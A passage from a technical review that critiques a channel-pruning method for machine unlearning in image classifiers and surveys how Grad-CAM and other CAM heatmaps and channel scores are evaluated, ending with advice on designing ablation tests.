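The method needs only one picture per target because Xu and colleagues expect different pictures of a target to select nearly the same channels. To check this, they calculated the Grad-CAM weights in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 for two pictures of tiger cats and two of boxer dogs. They then plotted the feature maps with the highest 20% of weights, keeping each map in its place on a grid. The two cat grids looked almost identical, as did the two dog grids. The cat grids differed from the dog grids but overlapped with them.

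Four pictures and a visual comparison are very little evidence for a step the whole method depends on. *Choose Your Neuron* supports the idea much better, with 10,000 pictures and a rank correlation of 0.817 within classes. But both tests looked only at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM's channel weights α can hardly vary in a ResNet-18. After that layer, the network only rescales each channel, adds the shortcut, sets negative values to zero, averages each map and takes a weighted sum. So if α is computed from the score before the softmax, a channel's α can change only with the share of positions where the block's output is positive.

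The method also selects channels in earlier layers, where the signal still has more nonlinear steps to pass through. The tests on faces used three to seven layers, and a test on image segmentation used 26. It would be easy to measure how much the channels selected from different pictures overlap in each of these layers, and to average over more pictures, as Gong and colleagues do with their activation differences.

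### Results on faces

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as baldness. Xu and colleagues trained ResNets to recognise two or three attributes and then removed one or two of them, with σ set to 5 and δ to 8% or 10%.

| Removed | Accuracy on removed attributes | Accuracy on retained attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 67.55% → 0% | Mouth Slightly Open: 92.50% → 91.56% |
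| Mouth Slightly Open | 92.50% → 0% | Bald: 67.55% → 66.56% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.18% → 0% | Mouth Slightly Open: 90.19% → 90.07%; No Beard: 96.11% → 95.78% |
| No Beard and Eyeglasses | 96.73% → 0%; 97.43% → 0% | Smiling: 85.56% → 83.06% |

Retraining from scratch and three other unlearning methods all scored 0% on every attribute, including those they were supposed to keep. These scores are not evidence that the new method is better, because Xu and colleagues treat every CelebA picture as containing every target (every face has a mouth, for example). Retraining without the target would therefore mean deleting the whole dataset, so the 0% stands for a network that could not be trained. The other three methods have the same problem, since they also forget whole pictures.

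In the thesis, Xu explains why he didn't delete only the labels or cover up part of each picture. Without the labels, the network could still learn from the pixels, and covering up the target would require another model that recognises it. But a network trained on all the faces without the "Bald" labels would at least have been a usable comparison, showing how well a network preserves the other attributes when it hasn't been trained to recognise baldness.

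### What 0% on a yes/no question means

The zero accuracies for the removed attributes are also odd. A network with no information about baldness would give random answers, which are right about half the time. To be wrong on every picture, a network would have to detect baldness and give the opposite answer, so reversing its answers would restore perfect accuracy.

Xu and colleagues don't say how they measured accuracy, but they probably counted only pictures that show the attribute. Most people in CelebA aren't bald, so a network that always answered "no" would get more than 67.55% of all pictures right, and the original network should do at least as well. If only pictures of bald people count, 0% means the edited network never recognises any of them as bald.

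Pruning can reduce accuracy on bald people to 0% without removing the network's ability to tell them from others. Suppose the original network outputs about 2 for bald people and −4 for everyone else, and classifies anyone with an output above 0 as bald. If pruning lowers every output by 3, the values become −1 and −7. The network now classifies no one as bald, but moving the threshold from 0 to −4 would separate the two groups as well as before. To rule this out, one could check how often a bald person gets a higher output than a person with hair. If the network could no longer tell the two groups apart, this would happen about half the time.

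The same problem affects whole classes. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports that accuracy on a forgotten class can be low because the final classifier suppresses the class, even though the internal features still encode it. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of how most class-level methods are evaluated.

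Xu and colleagues also removed "person" from two networks that find several objects in one picture, which is closer to the bus example. After the edit, DeepLabV3, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object, had difficulty recognising people but still marked a bus correctly. YOLOv5s, which draws boxes around objects, no longer detected people but still found horses and ovens. The evidence is a few example pictures, without accuracy figures.

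### Top-weighted channels against random ones

Xu and colleagues ran a better test of the Grad-CAM weights on AlexNet and VGG-13, both trained on ImageNet. They ranked the channels of the last layer by their weight for the tench, a freshwater fish, and pruned the highest-weighted ones in steps of 5%. They repeated this with random channels and with the lowest-weighted ones.

Pruning the highest-weighted channels quickly reduced accuracy on the tench, to nearly zero once 30% of the channels were gone. Pruning random or lowest-weighted channels over the same range hardly changed that accuracy. There was no fine-tuning, so the difference must come from the choice of channels. This is evidence that Grad-CAM's weights can find a group of channels that the network needs for a class, at least in the last layer of these two networks.

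The comparison with random channels is more informative than the one with the lowest-weighted channels. Because α can be negative, the lowest weights probably belong to channels that lower the tench's score. Removing them should raise the score, so it isn't surprising that the network still recognised the fish.

The experiment doesn't support Xu and colleagues' stronger conclusion that some parameters are associated only with the target. Average accuracy on the other 999 classes also fell as they pruned more channels, and that average can hide heavy losses on a few classes, such as other fish. The test covers only one class and doesn't compare Grad-CAM with other scores, such as one based on activations, which might also do much better than chance.

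The thesis gives figures for a similar experiment in which Xu chose the channels by ablation. In one layer of a VGG-11, pruning the top 30% of channels reduced accuracy on the unwanted class from 94.60% to 7.30%, while pruning a random 30% left it at 79.9%. In one layer of a ResNet-20, pruning the top 30% reduced accuracy on the unwanted class from 87.10% to 38.50%, and on the other classes from 80.48% to 70.62%. In an earlier layer, accuracy on the other classes fell to 65.14%. Because of this damage, Xu only fine-tuned the selected channels in that project instead of pruning them.

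### Does sparing shared channels help?

In another CelebA experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the comparison with retained targets, which they call "balancing". They compared pruning the selected channels in the last layer only, in six or seven layers without balancing, and in the same layers with balancing. The table gives the exact values from the thesis for the removed attribute and for the retained attribute that was harmed most without balancing.

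| Attribute | δ | Original | Last layer only | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No Beard** (removed) | 10% | 97% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Eyeglasses | | 97% | 93% | 39% | 96% |
| **No Beard** (removed) | 25% | 96% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Eyeglasses | | 98% | 97% | 83% | 96% |
| **Mouth Slightly Open** (removed) | 18% | 93% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Wearing Hat | | 85% | 83% | 37% | 83% |
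| **Smiling** (removed) | 30% | 85% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Wearing Hat | | 84% | 83% | 56% | 83% |

Balancing works on these measures. The balanced list is always a subset of the unbalanced one, yet pruning it has the same effect on the removed attribute and does much less harm to the others. Some of that protection would come simply from pruning fewer channels. Pruning a random subset of the unbalanced list, equal in size to the balanced list, would measure how much.

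Pruning only the last layer had little effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that information about the target remains in the other layers. But these networks are ResNets, and their shortcuts may explain part of the result, because a channel still receives input through the shortcut after its filter is removed. In AlexNet and VGG-13, which have no shortcuts, pruning 30% of the last layer made the tench almost unrecognisable.

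The choice of attributes also made the task easier. None of the published settings used a network that had to recognise both "Smiling" and "Mouth Slightly Open", although people often open their mouths when they smile. A channel that responds to visible teeth would probably be on both lists, so balancing would protect it. The method might then fail to remove "Smiling", or remove "Smiling" but damage "Mouth Slightly Open".

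*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) tests such a case on CelebA, with a vision transformer and without channel pruning. The network sorts faces into four classes by gender and smile, and the task is to forget only the non-smiling women who are labelled neither young nor as wearing eyeglasses. Two of the methods, Gradient Ascent and DELETE, reduced accuracy on these pictures to almost zero, but they also reduced accuracy on the other non-smiling women to chance level.

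### Inversion and membership attacks

Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone, so Xu and colleagues also tested the edited networks with a model inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct what a class looks like from the network itself. They trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, pruned the channels selected for the digit 3, and trained the network for one more epoch to restore its performance. The attack then produced only dark, jumbled images, much as it did on a network retrained without the digit.

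A membership inference attack predicts whether a picture was in the training set. Xu and colleagues trained 20 substitute networks and used their outputs to train an attack model to distinguish training pictures from others. After pruning and five epochs of further training, the attack's success rate on ResNet-20 networks fell from 95.62% to 0% for CIFAR-10 and from 94.91% to 0% for CIFAR-100.

According to the thesis, this success rate is recall, the share of training pictures that the attack correctly identifies. An attack that labels every picture as new has a recall of 0%, even if the network still contains a great deal of information about the class. This could easily happen here, because the attack uses the network's outputs. If the network no longer gives the removed class a high probability, the attack may label all pictures of that class as new.

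The additional training is a bigger problem. If it used only the retained classes, as seems likely, it would teach the network to stop predicting the removed class even without pruning. The paper has no control network with the same additional training and no pruned channels. This control matters especially because the method may have pruned almost nothing in some of these tests. For the ten digits, δ was 60%. If the classes' lists were unrelated, only 0.016% of the channels would be on the list for 3 and on no other, which is less than a tenth of a channel in a layer of 512. For CIFAR-100, with δ at 8%, the share would be 0.002%. The paper doesn't report how many channels the method pruned.

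Xu and colleagues give a reason to test the internal features directly. They argue that an attacker with access to the whole network could get information about a target from the second-to-last layer even if someone had removed it from the last. As evidence, they grouped the outputs of both layers in a VGG-11 and found similar clusters. The same argument applies to the layers before the last σ, which their method doesn't touch, and to the shared channels that balancing leaves in place. They didn't repeat the clustering after pruning.

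In a separate chapter of the thesis, about removing features such as age or skin colour, Xu says accuracy and membership inference are unsuitable for evaluating feature removal because both were developed for whole pictures. He instead measures how strongly the features are still correlated with the network's task and visualises which parts of the picture the network uses. His objection seems to apply to the CelebA results as well, since "Bald" and "Smiling" are also features of a picture.

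### Replications and later methods

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. Later researchers have worked on the same problem, mostly with other methods.

*i Forgot About You* (Hossain et al., 2025) is the closest work in purpose, since it also prunes face classifiers to remove single attributes. The pruned networks kept an accuracy above 93% on the retained attributes and predicted the forgotten ones only 0.11% of the time. The 0.11% figure has the same weakness as the zeros on CelebA, because a network that no longer predicts an attribute may still be able to detect it. The paper also reports substantially less information leakage.

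*Forget-It-All* (2026) supports the idea behind balancing with evidence from a different kind of model. It removes several concepts at once from image generators by switching off neurons. Switching off all the selected neurons made the generators forget the concepts but produced poor pictures. Sparing a few neurons that weren't tied to any particular concept made the pictures much better, and the generators still forgot the concepts.

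Other methods don't select channels. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu et al., 2026) deals with targets that don't coincide with a class label. It trains the network to do worse on the data it should forget while doing well on the retained data that is hard to affect. *Targeted Therapy in Data Removal* (2024) removes single objects using scene graphs, which describe a picture as a set of objects and the relations between them. It tests the removal by giving the edited model the information it needs to reconstruct a picture, including the forgotten object. Restoring everything except that object is stronger evidence of forgetting than a "no" from a classifier.

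*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* offers an alternative to either pruning a shared channel or leaving it alone. The method calculates a typical activation pattern for each class at several depths in the network, then finds the part of the unwanted class's pattern that the retained classes' patterns don't account for. It changes the next layer's weights so that they respond less to this part. A channel used for both cows and horses could therefore lose some of its effect on "cow" and keep most of its effect on "horse".

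## What tests of heatmaps show about channel scores

Nearly all published tests of CAM methods evaluate heatmaps. A researcher who prunes filters by Grad-CAM's weights because Grad-CAM did well in these tests assumes that a good heatmap implies good weights.

Even the heatmaps are hard to test, because nobody has an independent record of what a trained network uses. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as boxes that people have drawn around objects, changes in the network's output when pictures are altered, or networks built so that part of their behaviour is known in advance. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, calls evaluation a persistent source of disagreement. It points out that a sharp heatmap can misrepresent the network and that an accurate one can reveal an unwanted shortcut. If a network recognises cows by the grass, for example,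 an accurate heatmap highlights the grass outside the box around the cow, so it fails the localization test.

### Different weights, same heatmap

Suppose that one channel responds to a cow's head, another to its body, and a third to the whole animal. On one picture, their feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

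The weights 1, 1 and 0 give a heatmap with 2 in both upper corners and 0 below. The weights 0, 0 and 1 give the same heatmap, and so do 3, 3 and −2. The whole-animal channel has no weight in the first set, all of the weight in the second, and a negative weight in the third. No test that uses only this heatmap can tell the three sets apart.

In real networks, many different sets of channel weights can produce the same heatmap. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 usually has 2,048 channels with maps of 7 by 7 positions, so 2,048 weights produce only 49 values. At least 1,999 independent changes to the weights therefore leave the heatmap for a given picture unchanged. A CAM network uses the same weights for every picture, so two sets that produce the same heatmap for one picture will usually produce different heatmaps for others. In layers where Grad-CAM calculates new weights for each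 picture, other pictures can't be used to tell the sets apart.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap meant to explain what a network has learned should at least change when the network loses what it has learned. They compared heatmaps before and after replacing the trained parameters with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time. In a second test, they compared heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

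Only two of the methods fully passed both tests, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network was trained on correct or random labels. The similarity measures also sometimes showed a clear difference between maps that looked nearly the same to people.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM passed a test of whether its maps depend on the network's parameters, but Guided Grad-CAM was among the methods that failed. This matters for the original evidence for Grad-CAM, because participants in Selvaraju and colleagues' user studies saw Guided Grad-CAM maps.

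One step of the randomization test isolates the effect of the channel weights. In a CAM network, randomizing only the final linear layer leaves every feature map unchanged, so any change in the heatmap must come from the weights. Randomizing earlier layers as well changes the feature maps, so a change in the heatmap could then come from either the maps or the weights.

Passing the randomization test is still weak evidence for a ranking. Reversing the sign of every Grad-CAM weight and leaving out the ReLU would produce a heatmap that reacts to randomization just as strongly, but the channels would be in reverse order. The test is better for ruling scores out, and it can be applied to a ranking without a heatmap. A ranking by activation in the last layer, such as UnAct's on a ResNet, would not change if the final linear layer were randomized, so it contains no information about how the classifier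 uses the channels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how much failing the test means, because it found that the result depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network may produce a map that outlines the object, because there is nothing else to outline. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had found insensitive to the parameters, highlighted the relevant object in these pictures and passed the test. The paper adds that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

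### Removing parts of the picture

The most common tests today are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues made popular. In deletion, the researcher removes pixels from highest to lowest heatmap value and records the network's confidence in the target after each step. If the heatmap is accurate, confidence falls quickly, so the area under the confidence curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area indicates an accurate heatmap.

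Both tests use only the order of the positions, so they can reveal little about individual weights. In the earlier three-channel example, the weights were 2, 0.5 and −1, and the order before the ReLU was top left, top right, bottom right, bottom left. Any weight between 0 and 15 for channel 1 gives the same order. The deletion score would therefore be the same if channel 1 had a weight of 0.1, which ranks it below channel 2, or 14, which ranks it far above.

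Two related measures show the network only what the heatmap highlights. Average Drop is the average percentage by which confidence falls, and Average Increase is the share of pictures for which it rises. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that a useless method can excel at both. Their Fake-CAM produces a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. The network therefore sees almost the whole picture and stays as confident as before. On VGG-16 and the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set, the results were:

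| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

The deletion test exposes Fake-CAM, but the insertion test doesn't reliably. Fake-CAM had a better insertion score than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and a worse one on the other five networks.

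Poppi and colleagues proposed ADCC, the measure that Cai later used for ShapleyCAM, to close this gap. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

In ADCC, coherency measures how stable the heatmap is, and complexity measures the size of the highlighted area. Fake-CAM highlights nearly everything, so its complexity is close to 1 and its ADCC is close to zero. But ADCC also rewards small heatmaps when they are wrong. If a network recognises a living room by everything in it, an accurate heatmap covers most of the picture and gets a low score.

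Cai used random channel weights as a control, so the ADCC scores give some information about the weights. In the layer before the final pooling, Grad-CAM scored far above random weights, so its weights as a group are much better than chance, but this doesn't show which individual weights are right.

All these tests also have the problem that blacking out part of a picture makes it unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's confidence may fall because evidence is missing or because the picture is strange. Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which also removes the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and trains a new network on the altered pictures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recounts that several methods did about as badly on this test as a random ranking of the pixels.

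Although retraining solves one problem, the new network may use different evidence from the original. Suppose the original network recognises cows by the grass, and the heatmap correctly highlights it. If the new network learns to recognise cow faces once the grass is removed, it stays accurate and the correct heatmap gets a bad result. ROAR measures how much information about the class the removed pixels contained, whether or not the original network used it. Fine-tuning after pruning causes the same problem when testing lists of filters.

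ROAD ("remove and debias") avoids retraining. It replaces the removed pixels with values estimated from their surroundings, so that the edited picture stays closer to the images the network was trained on.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement for deleted patches affects the results. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested on 116 scans. They deleted patches in steps of 5% and replaced them with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan. In a fourth version, they excluded the patches from the transformer's attention, so the model didn't process them. The table shows the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, combines gradients with the attention weights of all layers.

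| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, no method was clearly better than a random order, probably because the black value lay far outside the normal range and disrupted the model wherever it appeared. Excluding the patches from attention separated the methods much better. The study concludes that rankings of methods depend strongly on the replacement. This is less certain for the top two methods, because their confidence intervals overlap under all four replacements. HiResCAM did clearly worse than Grad-CAM under every replacement except black, but HiResCAM's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover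 this model. The model also classified only 57% of the scans correctly.

Poolpol and colleagues also tested a version of Grad-CAM without a target class, which used absolute gradients and averaged the maps for the three classes. Its deletion score was 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order, while ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.336. Both versions weight the same feature maps, so most of Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order in this model came from the weights, specifically from their signs and their dependence on the class. The same change made almost no difference to HiResCAM, whose score went from 0.417 to 0.421.

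Some comparisons of heatmap methods also change the network being explained. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) replaces a network's pooling and classification layers with a convolution that produces one map per class, then averages each map to get the class score. The paper reports better results than Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and other methods on medical images, including in a test that removes patches of 33 by 33 pixels. But in a ResNet, averaging before or after a linear layer gives the same score, and CAM relies on the same fact. Soft-CAM's map is therefore the CAM map of the retrained network, and Grad-CAM would produce the same map there, apart from scale and the ReLU. Since the paper applied Grad-CAM to the original network, the difference on ResNet-50 probably comes from the training. Soft-CAM can also add a training penalty that makes the maps sparser, but the penalty applies to the weighted sum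 of channels, so it limits the number of bright positions without limiting how many channels contribute to them.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) is typical of how researchers now use these tests. Ahmed and Syfullah combine Grad-CAM with deletion, insertion and weight randomization, and conclude that their network's predictions follow the signing hand. Such tests can support a claim about which region the network uses, but they can't show what it recognises there. When Ahmed and Syfullah kept 6 of the 36 signers out of training, accuracy was 85.18%, compared with 96.37% in the main test. The network had probably learned some peculiarities of individual signers as well as the signs, and a heatmap on the hand would look the same whether or not it had.

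### Regions the network cannot see

A heatmap is wrong wherever it highlights a part of the picture that can't influence the network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network from VGG-16 in which a strip covering the bottom 24% of the picture can't influence the output. The network's last feature maps have 14 rows, and they permanently set to zero all weights that connect the lower nine rows to the next layer. The strip is smaller than nine fourteenths of the picture because the upper rows still receive input from further down. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

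The test pictures showed two animals of the same class, one of them in the invisible strip. For each heatmap, Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided its norm (the square root of the summed squares) inside the strip by its norm over the whole picture. On 100 pictures spliced together from ImageNet, this ratio was 22.7% for Grad-CAM, 28.8% for Grad-CAM++, 19.9% for Score-CAM, 21.0% for Ablation-CAM and 0% for HiResCAM. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49%, so all five methods highlighted the visible part more strongly, but all except HiResCAM also highlighted the animal in the invisible strip.

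The cause is that these methods apply one weight to a whole feature map. Suppose that the network reads only the top row of a channel, through a single linear layer:

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM's weight is 0.5, so the channel adds 1.5 to the heatmap in the top left corner and 2.5 in the bottom right, where its value doesn't affect the score. Ablation-CAM correctly measures the channel's contribution as 3, the amount the score drops when the channel is removed. Its heatmap has the same problem, because multiplying the feature map by any positive number leaves the bottom right corner brightest.

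The quality of a heatmap therefore doesn't show whether the channel scores or weights behind it are correct. In this example, the correct score for finding filters is 3, which equals $C_k$, the sum of gradient times activation. Multiplying Grad-CAM's weight by the summed activation of 8 gives 4 instead, because that product also counts activity that the network ignores.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem exists before training. In a random network with one convolutional layer of more than 20 filters and one linear layer, Grad-CAM's expected value in the invisible half is positive wherever the picture isn't black. But the random weights are negative as often as positive, so the weighted sum averages zero, and the expected value is positive only because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The experiment on the trained network is therefore stronger evidence than this proof.

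Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM produces maps that are blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, when only 24% is invisible to the network. It correctly identifies which positions in the feature maps the network reads. The error comes from enlarging the map, which matches each position only to the pixels directly under it, even though its value also depends on pixels further away.

### Planted cues

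Another way to get around the missing record is to teach a network a shortcut on purpose. Birchfield describes a small experiment of this kind in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook written largely by a language model. The training pictures showed cats and automobiles, and every automobile picture had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner. The trained network classified 98.0% of the test pictures correctly with the square in place, but only 63.0% without it. A network trained without the square scored 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively.

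Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the area of the square. With the square present, it did so in 100% of the pictures for Grad-CAM and 96% for plain saliency, which maps the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. It never did so for the network trained without the square. On clean pictures, the shortcut network's map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for saliency.

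The book treats the 92% as evidence for Grad-CAM. It argues that the network focuses on that corner whatever the picture shows, and that averaging the gradients over each channel removes noise, so Grad-CAM is better at revealing the shortcut when the square is absent.

One can also read the 92% as an error rate, because a heatmap of a clean picture should show what produced the score on that picture, and a clean picture has no square in the corner. The network also uses other evidence. If it relied only on the square, it would classify every clean picture as a cat and be right about half the time, assuming equal numbers of cats and automobiles, but its accuracy was 63%. A map that nearly always peaks in the empty corner misses this other evidence. An empty corner might count against "automobile", but Grad-CAM's ReLU is supposed to remove such evidence from an automobile map. Highlighting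 the corner is easier to justify for saliency, which measures how the score would respond to a change in the pixels, since painting the corner white would change the score.

The book's reading is more useful for a filter search. A channel that detects the square can keep a large weight on clean pictures, where it contributes nothing, and the large weight helps to find it. But a peak in the heatmap requires activation as well as weight, so something other than the square must activate these channels in the corner. It may be the edge of the picture, which convolutional layers usually pad with zeros. Checking whether the top-ranked channels respond to the square would turn the experiment into a test of channel scores with a known right answer.

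### Small changes to the picture

Changes to a picture that are too small to see can alter its heatmap without altering the network's answer. Earlier researchers found such changes by searching for them. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, calculated how large a change must be before it can affect a CAM heatmap. Their method, CORGI, first finds the lowest and highest value that each activation in the last layer can take if no pixel changes by more than a given amount. It then calculates the lowest possible heatmap value at a position from the lowest activations of the channels with positive weights and the highest activations of those with negative weights. The amount is safe if the 15 brightest positions stay brighter than all others even in the worst case.

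On a small network for traffic signs, the safe amount for a "no entry" sign was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the method's search range suggests, this is less than a quarter of one step in an 8-bit picture. With changes of up to 0.002, an attack moved one of the 15 brightest positions, and with changes of up to 0.07 it moved 12. In tests on two kinds of sign, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the safe amount, so the true limit lies between the two. Gu and colleagues also observed that the safe amount was almost always smaller for the heatmap than for the classification. CORGI takes about a minute per picture and works well only on small networks.

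In CAM, this instability comes from the activations, which change the heatmap and each channel's contribution, while the channel weights stay fixed for a given class. When Grad-CAM's weights depend on the picture, a ranking based on one picture is more likely to be unstable. Averaging over many pictures should help reduce the effect of accidental changes.

### What attributions cannot show in general

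Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether anyone can infer a model's behaviour from attributions, the numbers that a method assigns to the model's inputs. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline, such as an all-black picture:

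$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class rich enough to include models that behave the same near the current value but in many different ways further away. Networks with ReLUs generally meet this condition.

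Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 when the input is at its baseline of 0 and 3 when the input is at its current value of 2. Completeness requires an attribution of 3. But between those points the output might rise steadily, reach 3 early and stay flat, or climb to 5 and be falling by the time the input reaches 2. The attribution is 3 in each case, so we can't tell from it whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all models in the class, no rule for answering such questions from complete and linear attributions is better than guessing. They also found failures on average in experiments on eight datasets.

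The theorem can apply to channels if one treats their activations as the inputs and the layers above them as the model. It then covers Shapley values and integrated gradients for channels in early layers, where the rest of the network is complex. It doesn't cover the last layer of a CAM network, because the model above that layer is linear and linear models are an exception. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM's weights either, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues consider gradients reliable for very small changes and unreliable for larger ones.

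Predicting the effect of deleting a filter is also a different question from the one in the theorem. Deletion sets the channel to zero, which is often the baseline, and in the example with one input, the attribution of 3 correctly predicts the effect. With several channels, interactions can make this prediction wrong. In the earlier product of two channels, the Shapley values understated the effect of removing either one.

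*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a newer preprint, argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two features always occur together, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model isn't stable across models. For filter searches, this matters most when the score comes from an added classifier, such as CE-FAM's trained branch, because of the redundant-channel problem described earlier.

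Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to answer that question. They think this can work better than many complex attribution methods. To find out what happens without a channel, one would switch it off and run the network again.

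## Removing channels as a test of what they encode

Removing channels, or ablation, tests whether the network needs them. But the result depends on what replaces the missing values, which other channels the researcher compares them with, and whether the researcher measures accuracy on one class or all classes.

### Designing the test

A researcher who thinks that 20 channels encode "cow" could test this as follows:

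1. Choose the 20 channels on one set of pictures and test them on another. Channels chosen for their effect on particular pictures will look more important on those pictures than they are in general.
2. Remove all 20 together, without training the network any further.
3. Measure accuracy on cows and, separately, on each class that the network should still recognise.
4. Do the same with many random sets of 20 channels from the same layer, each with about the same average activation as the selected set.

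Suppose that removing the 20 selected channels lowers accuracy on cows from 90% to 30% and on horses from 88% to 80%. Removing random sets of 20 channels lowers it to 85% on cows and 83% on horses. Since removing 20 random channels lowers accuracy by about 5 points on each class, the other 55 points lost on cows are due to the choice of channels. Horses lose 3 points more than with random channels, perhaps because the selected set includes a grass channel.

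The random channels should come from the same layer because layers differ in how much damage a removal does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that removals did more damage in early layers than in later ones in all three networks they tested. The random channels should also be matched for activation, because removing a channel that is nearly always at zero changes almost nothing, so a random set full of inactive channels makes any selection look good. In the tench experiment by Xu and colleagues, the random channels came from the same layer but were not matched for activation.

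### Zero or the average

Setting a channel to zero can give later layers values they never received in training. Suppose a channel's value a is always between 9 and 11 during training, and a unit in the next layer outputs max(0, 9 − a). The unit always outputs 0 in training, so the layers after it never learn to handle any other value. Zeroing the channel raises the unit's output to 9. If accuracy then collapses, the cause may be this unfamiliar value rather than the loss of information. Replacing the channel's value with its average, 10, keeps the unit's output at 0.

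For this reason, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) fixes each removed filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images, which stops the flow of information but preserves the average signal.

However, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing channels with their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because many channels are inactive most of the time. If a channel is at 0 on nine pictures out of ten and at 10 on the last, setting it to zero gives it its usual value, while replacing it with its average gives it a value of 1, which it never takes.

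Setting a channel to zero also affects the class scores differently from setting it to its average. The grass channel from the earlier example has the value 2 on pictures with grass and 0 on the others, and half of the pictures contain grass, so its average is 1. With a weight of 1.5 for "cow", it adds nothing to any cow score after zeroing and 1.5 points to every cow score after averaging. Both replacements stop the channel from distinguishing pictures with grass from pictures without it, but zeroing also lowers the cow score by 1.5 points on average, so the network will predict "cow" less often.

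A channel that has the value 2 on every picture carries no information, yet zeroing it would lower every cow score by 3 points, while replacing it with its average would change nothing. A test of whether the network uses the information in a channel should therefore replace the channel with its average. Zeroing is the right test for someone who plans to prune channels, since pruning has the same effect.

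### Redundant channels

Removing channels one at a time can miss the channels that matter most. Suppose that two channels both detect cow faces, and that the cow score is

$$y = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$$

On a picture with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. A small change in either channel leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are 0. Removing either channel alone doesn't change the score, because the sum is still 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0. Ranking channels by gradient, first-order contribution or single ablation would put these two at the bottom, although the whole score depends on them.

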